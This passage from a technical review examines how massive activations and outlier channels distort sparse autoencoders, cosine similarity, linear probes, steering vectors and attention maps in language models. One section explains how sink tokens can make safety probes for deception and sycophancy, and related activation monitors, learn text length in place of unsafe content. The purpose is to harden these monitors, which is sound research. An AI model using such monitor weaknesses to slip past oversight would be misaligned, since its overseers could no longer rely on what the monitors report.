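Qwen-2.5-7B has the best score but the worst content error. Its SAEs leave 0.037% of the total variance unexplained but 33% of the content variance, a ratio of about 890. In all nine models the error along PC1 is negligible, so this ratio is almost exactly $1/(1-w_1)$.

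The model may make little use of some of the variance the SAE misses, so the missing share doesn't directly measure how much meaning is lost. Replacing Qwen's activations with the SAE's reconstructions raised the model's loss from 2.51 to 2.63, which is equivalent to raising its perplexity from 12.3 to 13.8. The model did get worse, but by less than missing 33% of the variance might suggest.

The score also depends on the length of the test texts. Delisle and Tan found that a publicly released SAE for Pythia-160M explained 97.6% of the variance on 128-token texts, 93.7% on 512-token texts and 88.1% on 2,049-token texts, although the share of content variance it missed barely changed (19%, 19% and 18%). First tokens make up a smaller fraction of longer texts, so PC1's share fell from 88% to 33%. The shares in the table come from paragraphs of at most 128 tokens and would probably be lower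 on long documents in some models.

### Important features that do not recur

In seven of the ten models Delisle and Tan tested, the 50 most important SAE features recurred less often across training seeds than the dictionary as a whole, though one would expect SAEs with different seeds to find the features that matter to the model. They counted a feature as recurring if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with some feature in the other dictionary. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 failed to recur, compared with about 27 of 50 random features. In Llama-3.1-70B, 38% of the top 50 recurred, compared with 56% of the whole dictionary. The problem grows with the first principal component's share of the variance and is absent in the two Gemma models, where that share is lowest.

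Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs across seeds, models and layers in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They found that the features that recur carry most of the signal needed for reconstruction and prediction, while the others have little individual effect. This is compatible with Delisle and Tan's result, despite the apparent contradiction, because the failure they describe affects only the top of the importance ranking. Over whole dictionaries, Delisle and Tan also found that more important features recur slightly more often. The failure still matters because researchers who rank features by importance usually look at the top ones.

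Two further tests show that the ranking depends heavily on how and where one measures damage. In GPT-2, excluding the first token's position from the measurement raised the top-50 recurrence from 5.5% to 70%, without retraining. The original top features had ranked highly mostly because of damage measured at the sink token. In the other test, the researchers replaced a feature's nonzero activations with other values it normally takes, instead of setting them to zero. Recurrence was 83% in GPT-2 but only 27.5% in Pythia-1.4B. So zeroing a feature exaggerates the problem in some models but is not its only cause.

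### Why each run rebuilds PC1 differently

A line can be rebuilt from tilted pieces in infinitely many ways. Suppose a token's vector is $1000\,v$, where $v$ is the PC1 direction. An SAE could use one feature that points along $v$, with an activation of 1,000. It could also use two features, each tilted 60 degrees away from $v$ on opposite sides:

$$d_+ = 0.5\,v + 0.866\,u, \qquad d_- = 0.5\,v - 0.866\,u,$$

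where $u$ is any direction at right angles to $v$. If both have an activation of 1,000, the $u$ parts cancel and the sum is exactly $1000\,v$. Another run could choose a different $u$, and its features would have a cosine similarity of only 0.25 in magnitude with these. A TopK SAE limits how many features are active but not how large their activations are, so both solutions are equally good as long as the pair fits within the limit.

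The example also explains why such features seem important. Removing $d_+$ leaves $500\,v - 866\,u$. The squared error is one million, the same as removing both features. Three quarters of it lies along $u$, which was absent from the original vector because the two features' $u$ components canceled.

Delisle and Tan call such partly aligned features tiles, and identified them by the squared cosine between each feature's direction and PC1. Features below about 0.01 recurred at the normal rate. Tiles, which fall in the middle range, recurred 0.0% to 2.6% of the time. Each model had between 38 and 106 tiles. They made up about 1% of the features in use, but their share of the total ablation damage was 2 to 66 times as large. A few dictionaries also had one or two features almost parallel to PC1, and these recurred in every run.

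To test the cancellation account, the researchers removed only the part of each top-50 feature that lies outside PC1, leaving the reconstruction of PC1 intact. This reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage in GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and two of the Pythia models. It reproduced 71% in Llama-3.1-8B, so the loss of PC1 itself probably plays a larger part there.

An L1 penalty should discourage tiling, because the tilted pair needs a total activation of 2,000, while one aligned feature needs 1,000. Adding a penalty to GPT-2's TopK SAEs raised the top-50 recurrence from 6.4% to 94.9%, while the reconstruction error and the number of active features changed by less than 1%. However, partly aligned features became more common instead of giving way to a single aligned feature. Their number rose from 65 to about 1,307 per dictionary, and the share that recurred rose from 3% to 72%. The penalty seems to have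 made the choice of tilted features reproducible rather than eliminating them.

The choice of SAE design therefore matters. In eight models, older SAEs with an L1 penalty had a top-50 recurrence of 95% to 100%. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs had the problem in the models with a dominant PC1, as did BatchTopK SAEs, which share one limit on active features across a batch of tokens. Doubling the width of the GPT-2 SAEs barely changed the median number of tiles, from 65 to 64. Initializing one feature along PC1 cut the median to one tile and raised recurrence to 68%, but the share of content variance the SAEs missed rose from 14.9% to 16.5%.

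Some features that align with a principal component are not accidents of training. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) examined features that are active on more than 10% of tokens. Many came in pairs that pointed in opposite directions, and some lay almost entirely within the first principal components. The team trained a new SAE on Gemma 2 2B activations after removing the directions that these dense features covered, and almost no dense features formed. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary features did not have this effect, so the dense features evidently reflect something in the model's activations. Some tracked a token's position in its sentence or paragraph, and others were linked to how uncertain the model was about the next token.

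The pairs arise because feature activations cannot be negative, so a single feature can represent only one direction along a line. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) shows that the best SAE for encoding a single number uses one feature if the number is usually zero and two features with opposite directions if it is usually nonzero. This theory also fits the finding that the pairs disappear in SAEs that allow negative activations.

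However, the PC1 features in Gemma Scope should not be equated with tiles. Lieberum and colleagues left out the beginning-of-sequence marker, where Gemma 2 has its massive activations. When Delisle and Tan left out such markers, PC1's share of the variance in Gemma-2-2B fell from 77% to 15%. The remaining PC1 may well be a direction that the model uses for ordinary tokens.

### Taking PC1 out of the SAE's job

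The main repair that Delisle and Tan propose is to bypass PC1. They subtract the average activation $\mu$ from each vector and remove the part along PC1:

$$x_{\perp} = (x-\mu) - \big(v_1^\top(x-\mu)\big)\,v_1.$$

They train the SAE on $x_{\perp}$, then add the PC1 part and the average back to its output before passing the result to the model.

The last step is essential because the model depends on PC1. Giving every token the same average PC1 value raised Qwen-2.5-7B's loss from 2.58 to 8.44. In GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, replacing each token's value with the average for its position barely raised the loss, so PC1 in those models mostly marks which token comes first.

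A second repair works on an existing SAE. The researchers leave the dictionary as it is but drop from the importance ranking every feature whose squared cosine with PC1 is at least 0.01. This excludes 0.7% to 3.9% of the features in use. The table gives the results of both repairs.

| Model | Top 50 that recur, after exclusion | Top 50 that recur, with bypass | Fall in content error with bypass | Fall in added model loss with bypass |
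|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 95.0% | 99.5% | 33.9% | 43.8% |
| GPT-2 | 77.5% | 73.0% | 2.2% | 8.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.5% | 94.5% | 4.9% | 3.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 90.0% | 92.0% | 1.6% | 10.4% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 96.0% | 95.5% | 1.9% | 10.6% |
| Pythia-160M | 87.0% | 83.0% | 1.4% | 7.8% |
| Pythia-70M | 81.5% | 81.0% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 96.0% | 93.5% | 1.2% | 4.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 92.0% | 94.5% | 0.8% | 2.8% |

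Exclusion improves the ranking about as much as bypass does, so someone who only wants a list of important features has little reason to retrain. Bypass also improves reconstruction, but the improvement is large only in Qwen. On tokens with massive activations, standard SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen use about 63 of their 64 active features on directions aligned with PC1. On ordinary tokens, the Qwen SAE still uses about 27 of the 64 this way, compared with one to three for the other two models. Bypass frees these features to represent content.

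To test whether the better-ranked features are also easier to explain, the researchers had one language model describe each of the top 100 features and another use the description to predict when the feature would be active. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Bypass raised the average score from 0.55 to 0.73 for Pythia-1.4B, and scores also rose for GPT-2, Qwen and the other Pythia models tested. But scores fell from 0.84 to 0.74 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.80 to 0.76 for Gemma-2-2B.

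Bypass hardly changed the results of sparse probing, which trains a probe on only a few SAE features, here 20, to recognize things such as the sentiment of a review or the topic of a news story. Accuracy averaged over four tasks was within one percentage point of the standard SAE's in every model. Choosing features by how well they predict a label apparently already avoids the tiles, so the confound matters most to people who choose features by how much damage ablating them does.

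One such use is steering, or changing a model's behaviour by editing its activations. The researchers tested it on sentences where the model had to choose between "is" and "are". They picked five of the top 50 features and replaced their values with those from a sentence whose subject was plural instead of singular, or the reverse. An edit counted as a success if it switched the model's preferred verb and if values from a sentence where only some other noun had changed did not. With the standard ranking, the success rate was 0% in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen. Exclusion raised it to 9.0%, 31.9% and 4.2% respectively, and bypass to 7.1%, 37.5% and 2.0%. Pythia-160M stayed at 0% and Gemma-2-2B at about 64% with every method. When the researchers doubled the size of the edits, the features chosen by exclusion succeeded 49%, 73% and 47% of the time in the first three models, while the standard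 top 50 still almost never worked. The repaired rankings therefore contain usable features that the standard ones miss, although copying their normal values is often too small an edit to switch the verb.

The repair also works for crosscoders, which are SAEs trained on two sets of activations at once to compare, say, two stages of training. In Pythia-1.4B, bypass raised the top-50 recurrence of crosscoders from 3–4% to 83–93%. Bypass has no effect when PC1 is weak. At the last layer of the same model, PC1 accounts for only 11% of the variance, and 96% of the top 50 recur without any repair.

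### Features that never fire

Outliers can also damage an SAE before training starts by causing dead features, which never activate on any input and so waste places in the dictionary. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) trained identically configured SAEs on language, image, protein and genome models for *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*. Almost no features died on GPT-2, but 72% did on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules.

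They trace the difference to outlier dimensions whose values barely change from token to token. If $w_i$ is the encoder's weight vector for feature $i$, the feature's score before $\sigma$ is

$$w_i\cdot x = w_i\cdot\mu + w_i\cdot(x-\mu).$$

Suppose one channel always holds about 1,000 and the others vary around zero by about 1. If a feature has a weight of −0.01 on that channel, its score shifts by −10 on every input. Ordinary variation in the other channels is too small to offset this, so the feature never fires. A weight of +0.01 makes it fire on every input.

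The severity of the problem depends on the ratio of the mean to the spread, $\gamma = \lVert\mu\rVert/\lVert\sigma\rVert$, where $\sigma$ is now the vector of the channels' standard deviations. At the start of training the weights are random. Across features, the constant term then varies roughly like a normal distribution with standard deviation $\lVert\mu\rVert/\sqrt{d}$. For a given feature, the other term varies across tokens with standard deviation $\lVert\sigma\rVert/\sqrt{d}$. Among 100,000 tokens, the largest value of the second term will be about $C = 4.26$ standard deviations above zero. A feature is dead if its constant term is too negative for even that token to rescue it, which has the probability

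$$P(\text{dead}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives about 0.001% for $\gamma = 1$, 20% for $\gamma = 5$ and 39% for $\gamma = 15$, with a ceiling of 50%.

In a TopK SAE a feature must also beat most of the others. With $k$ of $n$ features active, the approximate probability becomes

$$P(\text{dead}) \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad t_k = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right).$$

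For 64 active features out of 8,192, a $\gamma$ of 15 gives 98% dead features. AlphaFold3 has a $\gamma$ of about 15, and 98% of its features were dead at the start.

Simon and colleagues compared $\gamma$ with the share of dead features in 454 combinations of model and layer. The rank correlation was 0.82 for features that could never score above zero and 0.89 for those that could never reach the top $k$. The formula sometimes predicts too many dead features, because real activations include more extreme values than a normal distribution would, and these activate some features that the formula predicts are dead.

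Training alone revives dead features slowly. An SAE has a bias vector that could learn to subtract the mean, but in tests on artificial data with $\gamma$ of 30 or more, 75% to 90% of features were still dead after two million steps. Adding a loss that trains dead features on the remaining error, a common fix, also helped little at those values of $\gamma$. Mean-centering, done in practice by setting the bias to the average activation before training, was effective. It reduced the share of features dead at the start from 83% to nearly zero in ESM3, a protein model, and from 98% to under 5% in AlphaFold3. In ESM3, a centered SAE with 2,048 features also captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an uncentered one with 8,192 features captured 73.

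Earlier researchers had sometimes used mean-centering without explaining when it mattered. Simon and colleagues point out that Anthropic's first large SAE paper set the bias to the mean, but the company's later releases left this step out.

GPT-2 has a $\gamma$ below 1 and hardly any dead features, yet it is one of the models worst affected by the PC1 problem. The reason is that Delisle and Tan study massive activations, while Simon and colleagues study outlier dimensions. If a channel holds a value $A$ on a fraction $p$ of tokens and zero elsewhere, its mean is $pA$ and its standard deviation is $A\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The ratio of the two is

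$$\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}},$$

whatever the size of $A$. In Delisle and Tan's data, about 1.4% of GPT-2's tokens had giant vectors, which gives a ratio of 0.12. A massive activation therefore adds a great deal to the variance and little to $\gamma$, however large it is. An outlier dimension with the same value on every token does the opposite, raising $\gamma$ without adding any variance. Simon and colleagues also normalized each token's vector before computing $\gamma$, which shrinks the giants further.

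The cures are correspondingly different. Delisle and Tan subtracted the mean before training all their SAEs, and the PC1 problem appeared anyway.

Mean-centering failed on Evo1, a genome model in which 4 of 4,096 principal components account for 99% of the variance. Only features aligned with those four components could reach the top $k$, and 73% of features were dead at the start. PCA whitening, which rescales the principal components to equal variance, reduced that share to zero. Qwen-2.5-7B may have a milder form of the same problem. In its standard SAE, only 5,098 of 14,336 features fired on more than about one token in a thousand, and bypassing the first principal component raised the number to 7,638.

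### Scoring direction instead of length

Massive activations also make a token's vector longer, and length affects which features an SAE selects. The encoder scores a feature by an inner product, which is the length of the weight vector times the length of the activation vector times the cosine of the angle between them, so a vector ten times as long in the same direction gets ten times the score. The model's own blocks, however, receive the vector after RMSNorm, which removes its length.

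In *Size Doesn't Matter*, Naihin and Stambler (2026) replaced the inner product with a score that can ignore length. Leaving aside a learned scale, it is

$$s_i(x) = \lVert x\rVert^{a}\cos(x,w_i) + b_i.$$

With $a=1$ this is the usual score, and with $a=0$ the score depends only on direction. The value of $a$ is learned in training. On layer 18 of Qwen3-8B it settled at about 0.26, so a vector ten times as long scores about 1.8 times as high. When each feature had its own $a$, the average was 0.08 and none exceeded 0.5.

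Both kinds of SAE explained about 77% of the variance, but their features differed. Naihin and Stambler tested how well the single best feature could identify a labelled concept in eight datasets. Accuracy was 66.7% with the standard score and 81.3% with the new one. Most of the gain came from features that the standard SAE did not have. Only 13.4% of the standard SAE's 64,450 active features had a counterpart in the other SAE. The rest had 86% of their activations on the quarter of tokens with the longest vectors, where the standard SAE's reconstructions were on average 9.5 times as long as the originals.

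The new score did 3.5 points worse on sentiment and gained only 3.4 points on Gemma-2-2B. The score lost its advantage in the deep layers of models that use LayerNorm, an older normalization method that also subtracts the average across channels. A language model judged about a fifth of individual features interpretable under either score.

It is unclear how much of this is due to massive activations. A quarter of all tokens is far more than the one or two percent that carry them, so ordinary differences in length probably contribute too. Delisle and Tan's probing results also suggest that massive activations are not the only cause. When they used only the best feature, removing PC1 changed average accuracy by between −2.6 and +1.8 points, depending on the model. The datasets and dictionary sizes differ, but a gain of 14.6 points is unlikely to come from PC1 alone.

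### What filtering hides

Many SAE developers exclude giant vectors from training. Lieberum and colleagues excluded padding and the markers for the beginning and end of a text when they trained and evaluated Gemma Scope. For a chat version of Gemma 2, they also skipped the fixed text that precedes each user message, because its vectors are much longer. Alibaba's Qwen team dropped activations of extreme length when training *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of SAEs released as development tools. These activations occur most often on the first token. The report doesn't give the cutoff.

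Dropping the first token is enough in some models but not in others. Delisle and Tan found that it lowered PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 4% in GPT-2 and from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. The share was still 92% in Pythia-1.4B and 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B, because later tokens in those models also have massive activations. Llama's share also stayed high, at 91%, when the input lacked the automatic beginning-of-sequence marker.

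Filtering by length is more thorough and works well on ordinary tokens, but the SAE never learns to handle the tokens that the filter removes. Delisle and Tan tested Qwen-Scope on layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, using a dictionary with 50 active features. It explained 67% of the variance without the longest 0.8% of vectors and 77% with them. But including them also raised the error outside PC1 to about 21 times the content variance, far worse than if the SAE had always predicted the average.

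The researchers then trained filtered SAEs of their own. On ordinary tokens in GPT-2, the filtered SAE missed 13.4% of the content variance, the same as bypass. When used on every token, it raised the model's loss to 5.32, compared with 4.11 for the standard SAE. The sink is only one token in a text, but many heads attend to it, so a bad reconstruction there can disturb the processing of everything that follows. When a filtered SAE is used to replace activations, the original vectors should stay in place at the tokens it was not trained on.

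Normalization can hide the same errors. OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 center and rescale each token's vector before encoding it. For the same dictionary, content error is 1.03 times the total error in the rescaled activations but 10.9 times in the original activations. The median ratio is about 1.02 to 1.05 for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and the OpenAI dictionaries as their developers use them, and 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2, which covers the Gemma 3 models. A ratio near 1 means only that the reported score is accurate for the tokens and scale on which the developers computed it.

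Token filtering requires some knowledge of where a model's massive activations occur. The other repairs require much less. Mean-centering takes an average, and Delisle and Tan computed PC1 from 50,000 activations with a standard matrix routine. Neither procedure uses information about attention or step-up blocks, so a researcher could apply both without knowing that attention sinks exist.

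## What outliers do to probes, similarity scores and steering directions

A trained probe only has to predict a label, so it can give a huge but useless channel almost no weight, whereas an SAE has to reconstruct the outliers too. The evidence that outliers harm probes is therefore much weaker than the evidence that they harm SAEs. The risk is greater for methods that cannot learn to ignore a channel, such as cosine similarity, principal component analysis and simple averages over tokens.

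### One channel against four thousand

Researchers use cosine similarity to judge whether a model represents two words or concepts in a similar way. Take two unrelated tokens with 4,096 channels, each holding +1 or −1 at random. The positive and negative products roughly cancel, so the cosine is close to 0. Now set one channel to 200 in both tokens:

$$\cos \approx \frac{200^2}{200^2 + 4095} \approx 0.91.$$

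The tokens now look almost identical, although they match in only one channel. If two tokens match in every channel except that one, where only one of them has the 200, their cosine similarity is 0.30.

Principal component analysis responds to variation, so a channel fixed at 200 has no effect on the result. If the channel instead varies around 200 with a standard deviation of 50, its variance is 2,500. If the other 4,095 channels have a combined variance of 4,095, that one channel accounts for 38% of the total and becomes the first principal component.

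In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found such channels in real models and called them rogue dimensions. They drew 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia text and split each pair's cosine similarity into one contribution per channel. They then removed the channels that contributed most and measured how much of the variation in the original scores the new scores explained. The table compares a late layer from each of four 768-channel transformers with two older methods that give every word a single fixed vector.

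| Model | Average similarity of random pairs | Top channel's share of it | Variation explained without top channel | Variation explained without top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 81.9% | 23.2% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 4.6% | 4.8% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 56.6% | 30.1% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 12.4% | 15.0% |
| Word2Vec | 0.130 | 3.1% | 99.8% | 99.3% |
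| GloVe | 0.104 | 10.5% | 98.7% | 95.4% |

In GPT-2, the top channel contributes most of the average similarity score, but removing it leaves most of the variation between scores intact. The channel evidently raises most scores by a similar amount. In BERT and XLNet, a single channel largely determines which pairs score as similar.

Values in the rogue dimensions depended heavily on position and punctuation. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, pairs of first tokens had an average cosine similarity above 0.99, while tokens in other positions averaged 0.62. In today's terms, rogue dimensions seem to have included both massive activations and outlier dimensions.

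Setting these channels to zero in the final layer hardly changed the predictions of GPT-2 or XLNet, so the similarity scores mostly reflected channels with little effect on the output. In earlier layers, however, deleting massive activations can make a model collapse.

Timkey and van Schijndel also tested several repairs by comparing the resulting similarity scores with human ratings of word similarity. Standardization, which subtracts each channel's mean and divides by its standard deviation, worked best. Subtracting the mean alone did not fix the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue channels vary too much. After standardization, late layers matched the human ratings about as well as middle layers did, or better. The outliers had hidden how well late layers represent word meaning, so earlier researchers had concluded that those layers represent it poorly.

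Comparing differences between activations avoids part of the problem, because subtracting one activation from another cancels any value they share. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), for example, measures the cosine between a steering vector and the difference of two activations.

### How many dimensions a layer seems to use

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, measured effective dimensionality in 25 models by counting the principal components needed to explain a given share of the variance. In the middle layers of models with very large activations, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B and GPT-2, one or two components explained 50% to 90% of the variance. In models without such large activations, it took hundreds of components. The largest activations were around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B.

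The Llama result seems to conflict with Delisle and Tan's finding that PC1 holds 97% of the variance in Llama-3.1-8B. The choice of tokens probably explains the difference. Li and Subramani recorded only nouns, verbs and adjectives, whereas Llama's massive activations occur mainly on the beginning-of-sequence marker. GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 normally receive no such marker, so an ordinary word can come first and have the massive activations. A low effective dimensionality may therefore reflect a few giant vectors and be a poor guide to how a layer represents ordinary words.

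The giant values did little harm to Li and Subramani's probes. Halfway through Qwen2.5-1.5B, a linear probe identified a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense, 95.9% of the time, compared with 97.4% in Llama-3-8B. Accuracy in identifying a word's base form varied more, but showed no consistent relationship with outliers. It was 61.0% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 86.5% in Pythia-6.9B, which both have very large activations, and 69.4% in Gemma-2-2B, which showed no collapse in dimensionality.

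### Why most trained probes cope

A linear probe computes a score $w\cdot x + b$. If channel $k$ holds the same value $A$ on every token, it adds the constant $w_kA$, which the bias $b$ can cancel. If the channel varies for reasons unrelated to the label, training can shrink $w_k$. Standardizing the inputs can make good weights much easier to find, but it doesn't change which decisions a linear probe can represent, because the weights and bias can compensate for it.

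Suppose a channel is 1,000 on the first token of every 128-token text and zero elsewhere, while the other channels stay around 1. The mean square of that channel is about 7,800, compared with 1 for the others. Plain gradient descent has to use steps small enough for the largest channel, so the weights on the other channels learn thousands of times more slowly.

Regularization causes a different distortion because it penalizes large weights. A channel that varies by 100 can move the score by 1 with a weight of 0.01, whereas a channel that varies by 1 needs a weight of 1. Under the usual squared penalty, the penalty is 10,000 times larger for the smaller channel, so the probe may rely on the larger one even if it is less informative.

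The most direct test of whether outliers harm probes comes from *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, which trained linear probes to predict the next token from each layer of two 1-billion-parameter Qwen models, one standard and one with gated attention. The largest activation was 17,536 in the standard model and 378 in the gated one. On raw activations, the standard model's probes in layers 8 to 28 did worse than a uniform guess over the vocabulary.

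Standardizing each channel removed most of the gap between the two models. A smaller gap remained in layers 8 to 17, but leaving out the first token removed it. Training for longer at a lower learning rate also largely closed it. The activations contained the information, but the probes had not learned to extract it. Most safety probes separate only two classes, which is much easier than choosing among all the tokens in a vocabulary, so they may not fail as badly.

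In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) trained probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity on seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Rescaling every vector to the same length hardly changed the probes' accuracy, and probes that received only the length did little better than chance. The test does not rule out interference from a single dominant channel, because that channel still dominates after rescaling.

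### Which tokens enter the average

Many probes average over a text's tokens. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) gives the standard formula for a text of $n$ tokens:

$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w\cdot x_j.$$

If the first token holds 1,000 in one channel and the other tokens hold almost nothing there, the average for that channel is 50 in a 20-token text and 10 in a 100-token text. Ordinary values of ±1 average to about 0.1 over 100 tokens. The largest entry in the averaged vector then mostly measures the text's length. If the unsafe examples in the training data were longer, the probe could learn to detect length instead of unsafe content.

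A difference-of-means probe is more vulnerable because it has no trained weights that could shrink the channel. Its direction runs from the average of one class to the average of the other:

$$\theta = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}.$$

Suppose the texts in one class have 100 tokens and those in the other have 125. The giant channel averages 10 in the first class and 8 in the second, a difference of 2. If the real difference between the classes is 0.1 in each of 100 other channels, that difference has a length of 1. The giant channel then accounts for 80% of the direction's squared length. Leaving the first token out of the averages removes the problem. Researchers also build steering vectors by subtracting one class's average from the other's. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), for instance, uses averages over the tokens of each generated text.

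Several recent safety probes avoid the first token for reasons unrelated to outliers. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for deception, sycophancy and awareness of high stakes. For deception, they used only tokens from the model's reply because the system prompt contained the label. They did the same for sycophancy because it appears only in replies. For high stakes, they used the content of the user's message and left out the chat template's fixed tokens, which made up 53% of the tokens and diluted the average. All three rules exclude the beginning-of-text token. They also standardized the inputs for logistic regression, but not for difference-of-means.

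Other safety probes, such as those in *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), receive the full prompt and response. The paper standardizes the features for its probes that use an average or the last token. Another probe averages token scores over windows of 16 tokens and takes the highest average. A sink could have more influence here than in an average over the whole text, because it makes up a sixteenth of its window however long the text is. *$D^2$-Monitor* (2026), a safety monitor for language models that generate text by diffusion, normalizes activations before pooling them.

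In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), the choice of tokens explained only 0.6% of the variance in the performance of deception probes, compared with 70.6% for the system prompt used in training. All five options took their tokens from the model's response, so the comparison did not test what happens when a probe includes a giant first token.

It is safer to exclude sink tokens from the average than to remove them from the input. Owen and colleagues found that Gemma models predicted text less well without the beginning-of-sequence marker. A researcher can run the model on the normal input and then leave every sink token out of the average, including any after the first.

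Moving a probe between models is harder, since even training runs that differ only in their random seed can put massive activations in different channels. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes each activation by its angular distance from 600 reference points, which gives different models comparable coordinates. The probes average only over the model's completion, which excludes a sink at the start of the prompt. But completion tokens still have outlier dimensions, which could make all the angles small in one model but not in another. Standardizing each model's channels before computing the angles would prevent this.

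### How strongly to steer

Researchers steer a model by adding a vector $v$ to its residual stream, with a strength $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

The next block receives a normalized copy of $h'$, so the effect of steering depends on the length of $h$. Suppose the added vector has length 32 and is at right angles to the token's own vector. For an ordinary token of length 64, $h'$ has a cosine of 0.45 with the steering vector. For a sink token of length 1,120, as in the earlier worked example, the cosine is only 0.03, so the same addition barely affects the sink.

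A fixed strength is hard to compare across models, because activations tend to be longer in larger ones. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) therefore sets the strength as a fraction of the activation's length. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) does so separately for each token:

$$h' = h + \alpha\lVert h\rVert\hat v,$$

where $\hat v$ has length 1. With $\alpha=0.5$, this adds 32 to the ordinary token and 560 to the sink. The sink's new vector then has a cosine of 0.89 with its old one, a far bigger shift than its ordinary channels could cause. Many heads depend on the sink's key staying nearly constant, so it seems prudent to exempt sink tokens from this kind of steering.

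Using an average length for all tokens reduces the problem, but a sink raises that average more in a smaller sample. One sink of length 1,120 raises the average from 64 to 75 in a 100-token text, and to 170 in a 10-token prompt. Aparin and Gaintseva similarly found that the first tokens in Llama and Qwen models strongly skewed length statistics until the sample included many more tokens.

*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) uses the length of the average activation instead. Averaging cancels much of what differs between tokens but keeps what they share, so outlier dimensions could largely determine that length.

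Bajwa and Poesio scale each direction so that a strength of 1 moves the average activation without the behaviour onto the average with it, which avoids using activation lengths. Difference-of-means directions steered better than logistic regression directions for deception and high stakes, but worse for sycophancy. They are therefore still worth considering despite their sensitivity to outliers, if the tokens are well chosen.

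*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues, 2026) extracts directions for refusing harmful requests from the last token before the reply. In four models, it took 51% to 54% of the channels to cover 95% of the direction's squared length. A vector with normally distributed entries would need about 55%, so a few giant channels did not dominate these directions.

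There is little direct evidence that massive activations weaken steering. Li and Subramani write in their abstract that steering is less effective in layers with strongly compressed dimensionality. But the only exception they name in their results is DeBERTa-v3-Large, an older model whose dimensionality falls gradually. They also measured success by whether their own probe's prediction changed, and did not test the model's output.

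The length of a token's activation vector also affects how well a model tolerates strong steering. Aparin and Gaintseva turned activations sharply towards a concept and then varied only their length. Making them 20% longer lowered perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, while the measured effect on behaviour changed by at most about 2.5 percentage points. The reason may be that later blocks add outputs of roughly the same size as before, so they change the direction of a longer vector less. This is more likely than the researchers' suggestion that a longer vector leaves more room for other information, because RMSNorm removes the extra length before the next block reads the vector.

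## Why attention maps mislead when sinks are present

An attention map is a grid of attention weights, taken from one head or averaged over several. People often use these maps to explain a model's output, assuming that a token with a high weight must have mattered. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) made this assumption explicit in *What Does BERT Look At?*, where they described attention as naturally interpretable because a weight shows how much one word counts in the next representation of another. This assumption fails for sinks, which hold the largest weights in many maps but often add almost nothing to the output.

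### A large weight on a short vector

A head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors, so each token contributes its attention weight times its value vector. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.9 to a sink whose value vector has length 0.01, and 0.1 to a content token whose value vector has length 1. Their contributions have lengths 0.009 and 0.1. The sink looks nine times as important as the content token on the attention map, but it supplies only about 8% of the sum of the two lengths.

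The attention weight on the sink partly switches the head off, but it carries no information about the sink token's meaning.

### From no-op attention to norm-weighted maps

Clark and colleagues found the problem in BERT, which reads text in both directions and receives a separator token after each passage. They ran about 1,000 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs through the model's 144 heads. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to the separators. If attention were spread evenly, the two separators in a 128-token text would get about 1/64 of it.

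Clark and colleagues proposed that attending to a separator is a "no-op", a way for a head to do nothing when its function does not apply. In one head of layer 8, for example, direct objects attend to their verbs, while words that are not nouns mostly attend to a separator. Another possible explanation was that separators collect information about the whole passage for other tokens to read. Heads should then attend broadly when they process a separator, but they gave over 90% of its attention to itself and the other separator.

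To test this, they measured how much the model's loss changes when the attention weight on a token changes slightly. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to the separators becomes high, the effect was very small. The chain rule shows what this could mean. If $o_i$ is the head's output for token $i$, $v_j$ the value vector of token $j$ and $A_{ij}$ the weight, then

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_{ij}} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial o_i}\cdot v_j.$$

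A short value vector makes this derivative small, whatever the weight.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured the vectors' lengths directly. They wrote the head's output as

$$y_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O,$$

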